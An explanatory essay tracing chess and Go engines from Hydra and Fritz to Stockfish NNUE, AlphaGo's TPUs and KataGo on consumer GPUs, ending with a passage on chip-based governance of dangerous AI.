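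Hydra won its first tournament, at Paderborn in 2004, with 6½ points out of 7, ahead of Fritz and Shredder, two leading PC programs. It finished behind Shredder in a second event, then beat Shredder 5½–2½ in a match that August. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 137 points, but eight games are too few to establish the size of the gap.

Hydra's best-known result was its 5½–½ win over Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, in London in June 2005. (The Chessprogramming wiki gives 6½–½, which is impossible in a six-game match.) Taken at face value, the score implies a rating well above 3000. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted by ChessBase, adjusted for the small number of games and estimated about 2850. The same method gives 2806 for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Lorenz, Donninger and colleagues (2020) claim that Hydra "clearly crossed the 3000 Elo mark"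 in 2004, before any other machine. But they built and ran Hydra, and a match against one grandmaster is not enough to confirm their claim.

Adams was also poorly prepared. The grandmaster John Nunn noted that Vladimir Kramnik had insisted on receiving a copy of a PC program months before playing it. Hydra was a machine in Abu Dhabi, so Adams could not study a copy at home. The chess writer Mig Greengard saw nothing in Hydra's games that strong software could not have done, because Adams had not forced it to do more.

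### PC programs reach the world champion

A PC program had already beaten IBM's chess hardware once, ten years before the Adams match. At the 1995 world computer championship in Hong Kong, Fritz, running on a 90 MHz Pentium PC, beat a machine that IBM had entered as a prototype of Deep Blue. The machine used the hardware of Deep Thought 2, and Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase calls it Deep Thought when he recalls the win in Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview*. If Fritz spent 1,000 clock cycles on each position, it examined 90,000 positions per second, while its opponent examined several million.

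Fritz went on to win the title, but that single game is weak evidence that PCs had caught up. Less than two years later, Hsu's partly broken chip won all ten games against two of the best commercial programs.

By the early 2000s, there was stronger evidence that PC programs could compete with the best players. Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with a version of Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with the program Junior in 2003. Fritz played Kramnik on a server with eight processors, which few people would have had at home. At Bilbao in October 2004, however, it ran on a laptop that Nunn said came from "the local department store". It scored 3½ out of 4 against Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and Sergey Karjakin, all leading grandmasters. Hydra also scored 3½ out of 4 at the event.

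Hydra and the laptop were both winning nearly every game against grandmasters, so such games had become a poor way to compare the two machines. Four games each are too few to show that the laptop was as strong as Hydra.

In November and December 2006 Kramnik, still world champion, lost 4–2 in Bonn to Deep Fritz, the multiprocessor version of Fritz. It ran on a PC with two dual-core Intel Xeon processors, which were expensive but commercially available. The program reportedly searched about 8 million positions per second, one twenty-fifth of the 200 million usually quoted for Deep Blue. The chess chip Hsu had wanted to sell would have searched nearly four times as fast as the whole PC.

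Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a mate in one move. He could have made that mistake against any opponent, so the score exaggerates how badly he was outplayed. But he still failed to win a game, even though he had studied a copy of the program beforehand, which Adams could not do. Hsu had therefore predicted a match win about six years too early, and he was wrong about the need for a special chip. In 2009 a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. Despite its name, Pocket Fritz 4 used HIARCS rather than Fritz to choose its moves.

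### Whether Rybka passed Hydra

Fritz was no longer the strongest PC program when it beat Kramnik. Vasik Rajlich had released Rybka in December 2005, and it soon led the computer rating lists by a wide margin. Wüllenweber calls it "controversial but totally dominating". Rybka won four world computer championships from 2007 to 2010. The organizers annulled the titles in 2011 after concluding that Rajlich had copied from other programs. The dispute was about authorship and does not affect how well Rybka played.

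There is little direct evidence that Rybka overtook Hydra, though many accounts of computer chess say it did. In the FPGA thread, Buijs wrote that Rybka had "easily beaten" Hydra, but he only assumed that this was why Donninger gave up. In *Hydra vs. Todays Top* (2022), another forum thread, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman recalled that Hydra was still playing online around 2007 and that observers concluded Rybka had passed it at about that time. Kaufman, who had worked on Rybka, added that he had forgotten the details. His date conflicts with the Chessprogramming wiki, which puts Hydra's last game on the main chess server in June 2006. Neither poster cites a match score or a rating list.

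Robert Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz, also wrote that Hydra had been weaker than the best programs on multiprocessor PCs. He knew the field well, but he had spent his career competing against chess hardware, and he gave no results to support the claim either.

Ratings cannot show whether Hydra or Rybka was stronger, because Hydra's estimates come mostly from games against people and Rybka's from games against programs. Shredder played both, but a comparison through Shredder would depend largely on its eight-game match against Hydra.

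The Hydra project's later history is better evidence. Christopher Lutz, a grandmaster on the team, announced in June 2009 that the sponsors had ended it, without blaming Rybka. Greengard had suggested another possible reason in 2005, that the owners had little incentive to keep paying for a faster machine when the existing one was crushing top-ten players. But by 2008 Hydra's own team was advertising a new program, Cryptic, that ran on an ordinary multiprocessor CPU instead of FPGAs. The team intended it to be the world's strongest program on a single machine.

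Rybka probably passed Hydra between 2006 and 2008, since it kept improving after Hydra had stopped playing, but the exact date and the margin are unknown. There is much less doubt that later programs were stronger than Hydra. One poster in *Hydra vs. Todays Top* had tested Hydra on tactical positions in its prime and found it much stronger than anything else of the time. He reported that Donninger privately put its rating at 3100. Even if that was right, the poster expected the Stockfish of 2022 to beat Hydra easily.

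### What programmers could change in software

PC programs gained strength from faster processors and from methods that let them examine far fewer positions. One was null-move pruning, which Donninger helped popularize in a 1993 article. The program first tests what would happen if the side to move passed. Passing is illegal in chess and almost always worse than the best move, so a side that still stands well after passing should do even better with a real move.

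The program checks this with a shallow search. Suppose White is to move with nine plies left to search, and White's position already looks too good for Black to have allowed it. The program makes White pass, which uses one ply, and then searches six plies instead of eight. At a cost of six times per ply, this takes

$$\frac{6^6}{6^9} = \frac{1}{216}$$

of the work of the full search. If White's score is still high enough to refute Black's last move, the program skips the rest. If it is not, the program has wasted half a per cent of its effort and carries on as usual.

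Null-move pruning fails in zugzwang, where a player would like to pass because every legal move makes the position worse. Such positions occur mainly in endgames, so programs switch it off when few pieces remain. Hsu told Gasch that his new chip would include null-move pruning as an option, although he believed a fast enough machine with the right search extensions could do without it.

Late-move reductions, which spread among PC programs in the mid-2000s, depend on good move ordering. If the most promising moves come first, the twentieth is rarely the best. The program therefore searches the first few moves to full depth and later ones perhaps two plies less deeply, which cuts the work on each later move by a factor of about 36. If a late move scores unexpectedly well, the program searches it again at full depth. A program that reduced the wrong moves would miss sacrifices and quiet winning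 moves, so programmers have continually adjusted the rules for choosing which moves to reduce.

Together these methods reduce the work each extra ply requires. At 8 million positions per second, Deep Fritz could examine about 1.4 billion in three minutes. If every ply multiplied the work by six, it could search a little under 12 plies in that time. If pruning cut the multiplier to three, it could search 19. IEEE Spectrum reported that Fritz looked about 16 plies ahead in 2005. A 16-ply search with pruning is less reliable than one that includes every move, but these programs gained more from searching deeper than they lost by skipping moves.

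Deep Blue's designers could have pruned whole branches near the root, where software ran the search, before they reached the chips, but they could not add a new pruning rule to the last four plies, because the chips searched those in hardware.

Programmers also needed a way to tell which changes helped. Most changes to a mature program are worth only a few rating points, and detecting such a small gain takes a very large number of games. If half of all games are draws and the two versions are almost equal, the 95% margin of error on the average score after $N$ games is about

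$$\frac{1.96 \times 0.354}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A gain of 5 rating points raises the expected score by only 0.72 percentage points. Reducing the margin of error to that size takes about 9,300 games, or about 58,000 for a gain of 2 points.

Testing on this scale is practical for a PC program because anyone can run a copy and a fast game takes less than a minute. Stockfish, a free program first released in 2008, has relied on a system called Fishtest since 2013. Volunteers' computers play the current version against a proposed one, and the developers usually accept a change only after it passes a statistical test. Fifty changes worth 2 points each would add about 100 points if the gains were additive. Deep Blue's team had set most of its 8,000 weights by hand, and the full machine played six games in its final form. Hydra also existed as a single cluster, so its builders could never have tested it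 this way.

Stockfish's largest single change was its adoption in 2020 of a neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Yu Nasu had introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. Hsu had named shogi in 1999 as a natural next target for a hardware machine. Stockfish's first version of the network had about 41,000 inputs for each player, each either on or off. An input stood for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e4". At most 30 of each player's inputs were on at a time, one for each piece other than the kings.

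The first layer held a column of 256 weights for each input and added up the columns of the inputs that were on. A full calculation took up to 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions per player. But an ordinary move only switches off the input for the piece's old square and switches on the input for its new one, so the program kept the old totals, subtracted one column and added another, which took 512 operations. A capture required subtracting one more column. Only a move by a player's own king forced a full recalculation of that player's totals.

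The remaining layers were small, with about 17,400 multiplications in all. The network used small whole numbers, and a modern PC processor can multiply 32 of these with one instruction, so even these layers needed only several hundred such instructions. A GPU would have been a poor fit because it works best on large batches of positions, while alpha-beta search needs the result for one position before it can determine which to examine next.

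NNUE made Stockfish examine fewer positions per second, but the new version beat the old one decisively because it evaluated positions much better. The developers could then improve the evaluation by training new weights and distributing them in a new file. According to Wüllenweber, one man working for ChessBase spent nearly a year replacing Stockfish's network with a larger one, mostly on training and testing. ChessBase, which had once paid for Brutus, sold the result in 2021 as Fat Fritz 2 and was soon in a dispute over Stockfish's licence.

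From 2021 Stockfish's developers trained the network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, a program with a much larger network that volunteers had trained on GPUs. Stockfish has won most of the leading tournaments for chess programs since 2020. In 2026 it is still free to download, runs on a PC without any special card, and plays far better than any human.

### Why reprogramming did not save Hydra

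Hydra's circuits could be reprogrammed, which complicates any explanation that blames its decline on inflexible hardware. Donninger could have rewritten the search of the last three plies to include late-move reductions, and Hydra's software on the PCs was as easy to change as Fritz. Barrett and Isaac's *River Chess Engine Final Report* describes a project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put alpha-beta and quiescence search on an FPGA and reached an estimated rating of about 2200, roughly Belle's level.

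But changing an FPGA design takes much more work than changing a program. According to Macon, Donninger wrote Hydra's hardware functions first in the programming language C and then in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A new idea had to work in both versions, fit into the remaining quarter of the chip and finish within the clock cycle. It then had to be tested on a handful of cards, while a PC programmer could try several ideas in a day on any available computer.

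NNUE would not have fitted in the memory of the FPGA described in the Chessprogramming wiki, which had 96 blocks of 4,096 bits, or about 49 kilobytes in total. The first layer of the 2020 network had about 10.5 million weights of two bytes each, or 21 megabytes, more than 400 times as much. Current FPGAs have far more memory and could run such a network. matthewlai noted that putting the CPU and the rewirable circuits on one chip would remove the delay between them.

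The history of Hydra therefore does not rule out that a well-funded team could build an FPGA machine today that beats Stockfish on a PC. Hyatt's explanation for why nobody has is that PC processors had become so fast, and had so many cores, that an FPGA was no longer "worth the effort and hassle".

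## AlphaGo's TPUs and the consumer graphics card

Unlike Hydra's rewirable circuits, which Donninger still had to design for chess, the chips that ran AlphaGo were not built for any game. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, had written a Go program that spent nearly all its time multiplying matrices, and Google already had a chip for that, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The methods that worked in chess had not worked well in Go. The board has 361 points, most of which are legal moves for much of the game, and nobody had found a good formula for evaluating positions. The best earlier programs estimated who was ahead by playing fast, partly random games from a position to the end, which brought them to strong amateur level. AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to evaluate positions.

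### A search made of multiplications

AlphaGo Zero, the version DeepMind published in October 2017, does both jobs with one network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the search uses it. The program builds a tree of positions through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the result in the running average for every move on the path. After the simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

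On the way down the tree, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average estimate for the move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ counts how often the program has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often. Suppose that $c$ is 1.1 and the program has run 100 simulations on two moves:

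| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The next simulation tries B. The network preferred A, but B has done better than expected, so the search shifts its effort.

This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, averages the estimates below a move, while alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every step. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging suits a neural network because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search carries them up to the root of the tree.

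Choosing moves by the formula takes little arithmetic, but evaluating a position takes a great deal. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the size of the network in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, as 20 blocks with 256 channels. Each block has two main layers. A layer calculates 256 new numbers for every point on the board from the 256 numbers at that point and at each of its eight neighbours. One evaluation therefore takes about

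$$9 \times 256 \times 256 \times 40 \text{ layers} \times 361 \text{ points} \approx 8.5 \text{ billion multiplications.}$$

On a chessboard, which has 64 squares, the same network needs about 1.5 billion operations, while the small NNUE network in Stockfish needs only tens of thousands. A processor that multiplied large blocks of numbers quickly would therefore speed up nearly the whole Go program, even if it could do little else.

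### The first TPU

Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for reasons unrelated to Go. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the chip to a 2013 forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech would force Google to double its data centres. The engineers first tried FPGAs but found that they performed worse than the GPUs of the time. They then designed and built an ASIC and had it running in Google's data centres in 2015, 15 months after starting the design.

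At the centre of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid in advance. Inputs then enter from the left and move across it one cell per clock cycle, so each input meets all the weights it needs without further trips to memory. This saves energy, because reading a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic. At 700 MHz, with a multiplication and an addition in every cell, the peak rate is

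$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 700 \text{ million} \approx 92 \text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

The designers kept the cells small by using 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Eight bits are usually precise enough for inference, but nearly all training at the time used floating-point numbers, so Google bought GPUs for training. The TPU also left out most of the circuitry that lets a CPU run varied programs, and its control circuits took up 2% of the chip.

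Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average, it ran 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80, a data-centre GPU, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Almost all the researchers had worked on the chip, and some of their choices favoured it. They ran most of the CPU tests in floating-point arithmetic, and estimated that using 8-bit arithmetic for all of them would cut the TPU's lead over the CPU in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Google's services also had strict limits on response time, and in the one case with published figures, a seven-millisecond limit held the CPU and the GPU to about 40% of their maximum speed. Nvidia had since released the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak, though it drew much more power.

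One of the six test networks came from AlphaGo. The paper does not say which, but a number in the table of networks shows that it is CNN0. A Go network uses each weight once for every point on the board. With eight positions in a batch, as in AlphaGo Zero's search, that makes 361 × 8 = 2,888 uses each time the chip loads the weight, exactly the value listed for CNN0.

The network that was probably AlphaGo's suited the TPU because it reused each weight many times. The chip's memory was slow relative to its arithmetic, so its arithmetic grid stayed busy only if the chip used each weight about 1,350 times per load. Four of the other networks used each weight 64 to 200 times per load and spent much of their time waiting for memory. One of them reached only 2.8 trillion operations per second. The probable AlphaGo network reached 86 trillion, close to the chip's maximum, and ran about 25 times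 as fast as it did on one K80 processor.

AlphaGo accounted for little of the TPU's use. Its type of network made up about 5% of the chip's work at Google. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) lists search ranking and Street View among the products that ran on the same hardware. The chip had about a dozen instructions, for tasks such as loading weights, multiplying and returning results, and none was specific to Go. The tree search ran on the host computers' ordinary processors. DeepMind could change all of AlphaGo's knowledge of Go by loading a new file of weights, whereas Hsu had needed new circuits to add knowledge of one kind of rook position to Deep Blue.

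### From 176 GPUs to four TPUs

DeepMind named the first versions of AlphaGo after the players they beat. The ratings below come from an internal tournament with five seconds per move:

| Version | Result | Processors used for play | Rated power | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | about 40,400 W | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | about 10,300 W | 3,739 |
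| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | about 860 W | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | about 860 W | 5,185 |

The power figures are calculated from Jouppi and colleagues' server ratings: 1,838 watts for a server with eight GPU processors and 861 watts for one with four TPUs. They agree with a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which shows just over 40,000 watts for the first version and about 10,000 for the second. Rated power is what the cooling must be able to handle. Real consumption is lower, and a busy TPU server drew about 384 watts.

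The same measurements help separate the effect of the chips from that of the program. If the 176 GPUs were K80 processors, and one TPU did the work of 25 of them, then AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs were about seven times as fast as the machine that beat Fan Hui, at a quarter of the rated power. With this faster hardware, and some help from larger networks and better training, the program gained about 600 rating points. AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, which together were probably slower than the original 176 GPUs, but its rating was more than 1,400 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's.

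A version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training had already played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. It won 100–0, using four TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver and Hassabis list several differences between the versions and conclude that "it is the algorithmic change that makes the system much more powerful and efficient". DeepMind had an obvious interest in crediting its own research, but hardware cannot explain the win, because AlphaGo Zero used far fewer chips.

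DeepMind measured part of this change by training four networks on the same set of games, each with a different combination of the old and new designs. Switching to a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, raised the rating by more than 600 points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more, partly because one network needs less computation than two. The games came from the finished AlphaGo Zero, so the experiment measured how much the designs helped when good training data already existed.

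Most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee did not depend on learning without human games, the feature that made Zero famous. AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and training method but started from human games, was already 1,100 Elo points ahead of AlphaGo Lee.

The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without search. On each turn it evaluated the position once and played the most probable move. It was rated 3,055, less than 100 points below the version that ran on 176 GPUs. One evaluation of this 40-block network took about 34 billion operations, counting both multiplications and additions. The server CPU in Google's comparison, with a floating-point peak of 1.3 trillion operations per second, could have finished an evaluation in a fraction of a second. Within two years of the Fan Hui match, a computer with no GPU or TPU could in principle have played Go nearly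 as well as the 176-GPU version, if its owner had the network's weights.

### Thousands of chips to train, four to play

DeepMind did not publish the weights, and producing them took far more hardware than using them. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. In each position, the search shifted effort towards moves that turned out well, so its choice was usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

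$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is the network's forecast of the result and $z$ is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term compares the network's move probabilities $p$ with $\pi$, the share of the search that each move received, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The improved network guided the next round of games, which gave it better examples to learn from.

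Playing these games took most of the computation, because the program ran hundreds of network evaluations to choose each move. AlphaZero used this method for chess, shogi and Go, training separately for each. According to Silver and colleagues, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the training games, while 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the weights. Nearly all the chips in this training run were therefore doing inference, and Google had not designed them for training.

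In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. The four-TPU machine that later ran the finished program would have needed about 1,250 times as long to play them, or more than 15 months.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The finished AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, with one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64% that corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many. Stockfish still used a handwritten evaluation function.

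Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Stockfish ran 64 threads, or simultaneous streams of calculation, but had only one gigabyte for its table of positions already searched. It examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, so the table had roughly one byte for every four positions and could keep only a small fraction of them. The fixed minute per move was another handicap, because Stockfish normally varies its time per move according to the position. It also played without its usual opening library, and the version was about a year old.

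DeepMind also ran a 100-game match from each of the 12 most popular human openings, which reduced the importance of an opening library. AlphaZero won 290 of those 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24. In 2018, DeepMind reported a new match of 1,000 games with three hours per player and a much larger hash table for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its lead was about 50 rating points, half the earlier figure, so the critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the gap.

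The fairness of the hardware is harder to judge. Four TPUs could do over a hundred times as many 8-bit operations per second as a server CPU, but they would not have helped Stockfish, because alpha-beta search does not consist of large matrix multiplications. Power ratings allow a rough comparison. Google's server with two 18-core CPUs, which is similar in size to Stockfish's machine, was rated at 504 watts, compared with 861 for the TPU server. By that measure, AlphaZero had less than twice Stockfish's resources.

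### How GPU programs caught up

Since AlphaZero's weights were secret, other programmers had to produce their own. Facebook reimplemented AlphaZero for Go as ELF OpenGo and trained it on 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPUs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the program reached a superhuman level after nine days. The whole run lasted about two weeks, and by Wu's count the final network required 74 GPU-years of computation.

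Running the finished program took much less computing power than training it. Facebook AI's *ELF OpenGo* reports that the program, using a single GPU, had a 20–0 record against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who could think for as long as they liked. Facebook released the weights along with the code, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run a superhuman Go program. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers still lacked the computing power to repeat the training, even with the code.

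Leela Zero, started by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had no data centre of its own and trained over several years. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) explains that volunteers donated time on their GPUs. Bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of the run, and the project later used some games from ELF's networks. By the time Wu tested it, Leela Zero was well ahead of ELF's final version at an equal number of simulations, but its latest networks were twice the size of ELF's, so each simulation took more computation.

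The same approach worked in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a separate chess version that took its game-playing code from an existing program, Sjeng, and relied on a community effort to produce the weights. This version became Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer championship in 2019. Volunteers had reproduced the kind of program that DeepMind trained on 5,000 TPUs.

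David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, showed that the training itself could take far less computation. His Go program KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about one fiftieth of ELF's training computation. It then beat ELF in three 400-game matches on a single V100, scoring 60% to 64%. Wu estimates that KataGo used at most a tenth of Leela Zero's training computation, though his records for Leela Zero were incomplete.

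To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, each time leaving out one improvement, and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and briefly on the rest, so games finish sooner | 1.37 times |
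| Forced trials | Makes the search test unlikely moves, then removes the wasted trials from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives distant parts of the network's board a summary of the whole position | 1.60 times |
| Reply prediction | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 times |
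| Go-specific inputs | Tells the network about features such as stones that the opponent can trap | 1.55 times |

The ownership method shows why such changes can save so much computation. In AlphaZero's training, a whole game produces one result, win or loss, which doesn't indicate which part of the board decided it. KataGo is also trained to predict who owns each of the 361 points at the end, so if it misjudges a group of stones in one corner, the error shows up in that corner.

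The six factors multiply to a saving of about nine times, well short of fifty. Wu suspects that nine is too low, since several of the methods were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also started with a small network that took less than a twentieth of the compute to run that the final one did, and moved to larger networks as it improved. The methods in the last two rows of the table depend on knowledge of Go and account for a factor of about 2.6, while the four general methods account for about 3.6.

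Wu did not test KataGo against AlphaZero because DeepMind had never released it. Estimates based on shared opponents are not a reliable substitute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) used this method to estimate the strength of one AlphaZero agent with 800 simulations per move. The estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman, depending on the reference opponent.

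### Forty-eight TPUs and one graphics card

The tests above used data-centre GPUs, or a GPU of unspecified type, so they do not directly show how an ordinary gaming PC compares with AlphaGo's hardware. Peak rates give a first estimate. The 48 TPUs that played Lee Sedol had a combined peak of

$$48 \times 92 \approx 4{,}400 \text{ trillion 8-bit operations per second.}$$

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer card from 2025, has a peak of about 838 trillion operations per second. The combined peak of AlphaGo's 48 TPUs was more than five times as high, but they were rated at over 10,000 watts, compared with 575 for the card. AlphaGo Zero beat the 48-TPU version with four TPUs, whose combined peak was about 370 trillion, less than half the card's.

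Peak figures are easy to misuse. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the same card, which would put it much closer to the 48 TPUs. That figure is for 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because the weights are zero. Each condition doubles the figure, and neither applies to an ordinary 8-bit network. Real programs also fall short of the peak by very different amounts. Google's two image-type networks ran on the same TPU at 86 and 14 trillion operations per second. The 48 TPUs also have to share one search across many machines, which can waste much of their speed, as it did with Deep Blue's chips.

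The comparison with four TPUs leaves a good margin for such losses, because the card could match their combined peak while running at 44% of its own. With a network as good as AlphaGo Zero's, the card should therefore beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. KataGo's free weights are at least as strong as those of ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals on one GPU. Nobody can test the card against AlphaGo Lee, which no longer plays.

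Go programs, like chess programs before them, moved to hardware that anyone could buy. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and Hsu found no market for a successor, but Google had many other uses for its TPUs. It went on to build new generations for training as well as inference, and from 2018 it rented them to outside customers.

Unlike the PC processors that overtook Deep Blue and Hydra, the graphics card caught up with the help of specialized circuits. Jouppi and colleagues had expected later GPUs to improve at inference, and since 2018 Nvidia has built units into its gaming cards for matrix multiplication, the operation Google's chip specializes in. Go players at home can now use these cards instead of Google's chip.

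## Four views on controlling dangerous AI through chips

Most proposals for controlling AI chips cover those in large data centres, on the assumption that the most dangerous AI systems need thousands of them. They leave gaming cards alone, including one that could probably beat AlphaGo Lee. Some researchers think controls on data-centre chips will work for as long as progress in AI depends on computing power. Others expect better algorithms to make dangerous systems possible on ordinary computers, so that the controls only delay them. Some propose building limits into the chips themselves, while critics of chip controls would rather rely on defences against misuse and on rules about how people use AI. These views overlap, and several researchers have contributed to more than one. Few researchers in this debate argue from chess or Go, so what the history of game-playing hardware implies for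 each view is mostly inference.

### Chips as a lasting control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things AI developers need. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or leaked model weights for almost nothing, while a chip is a physical object that can do only one person's work at a time. The paper bases its argument on four properties of AI chips.

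AI chips are detectable, because large AI systems need industrial buildings and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading data-centre GPU of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Finally, AI chips are quantifiable. An inspector can count them, look up their speed and work out how large a training run they could support.

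The last property is that few firms can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones and depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs when the paper appeared. A government can therefore influence nearly the whole supply by working with a few companies. Controls on these chips would also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They recommend excluding consumer hardware from controls, partly to protect privacy.

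They admit that these advantages are slowly weakening. Algorithms need fewer operations each year for the same result, chips get cheaper, and developers may learn to split one training run among many small data centres. They also accept that gaming hardware may not always be harmless, writing that "no foundational facts" rule out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, although it would be less efficient.

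Heim had already examined this problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which measures the combined effect of cheaper chips and better algorithms as the performance a developer gets for a given sum. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such progress has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, and a performance effect, which gives everyone a more capable system for the same money.

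Suppose a dangerous capability requires as much training as $10 billion buys today. A large company spends $1 billion on training, a smaller firm $10 million and a research group $100,000. Their budgets stay the same while efficiency improves, and the table shows what each budget is worth at today's efficiency:

| Gain in efficiency | Company | Smaller firm | Research group | Who has the capability |
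|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 | Nobody |
| 10 times | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 million | The company |
| 1,000 times | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | The company and the firm |
| 100,000 times | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | All three |

Pilz and colleagues cite advances in image-recognition algorithms that halved the necessary computation every nine months, and advances in chips that doubled speed per dollar every two years. At those rates, the company would reach the capability in just under two years, the firm in about five and a half, and the research group in about nine. By the time the research group did, the company could train a system with 10,000 times as much effective computation as the capability requires.

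In this example the company's proportional lead stays the same. Pilz and colleagues expect it to grow in practice, because the largest developers keep raising their budgets and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. Regulators who watch those developers would then usually learn of a new danger before it spread, and could use that time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

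The performance effect matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could improve them very little and others could catch up. A ceiling may also explain what happened in chess, although that is an inference. Once a machine had beaten the best human player, a stronger one was worth little to a sponsor. Hsu found no backers for a successor to Deep Blue, and Hydra's owners stopped paying for it, while PC programmers continued to improve their software. General AI has no obvious ceiling, and developers have kept spending. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023.

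They also cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to support the importance of computing power. Sutton argued that simple methods which exploit more computation keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge, and his examples include chess and Go. Deep Blue only partly fits that argument, since its designers spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches working on its chess knowledge.

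### Chip control as a way to buy time

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that having stronger AI systems at the top offers little protection if weaker ones are already dangerous. He argues that whether a system could manufacture a pandemic depends mainly on its absolute ability, and that stronger systems elsewhere will help only if their owners use them to protect everyone else. He doubts that they would, because capable people and powerful institutions have not managed to stop risky research on viruses.

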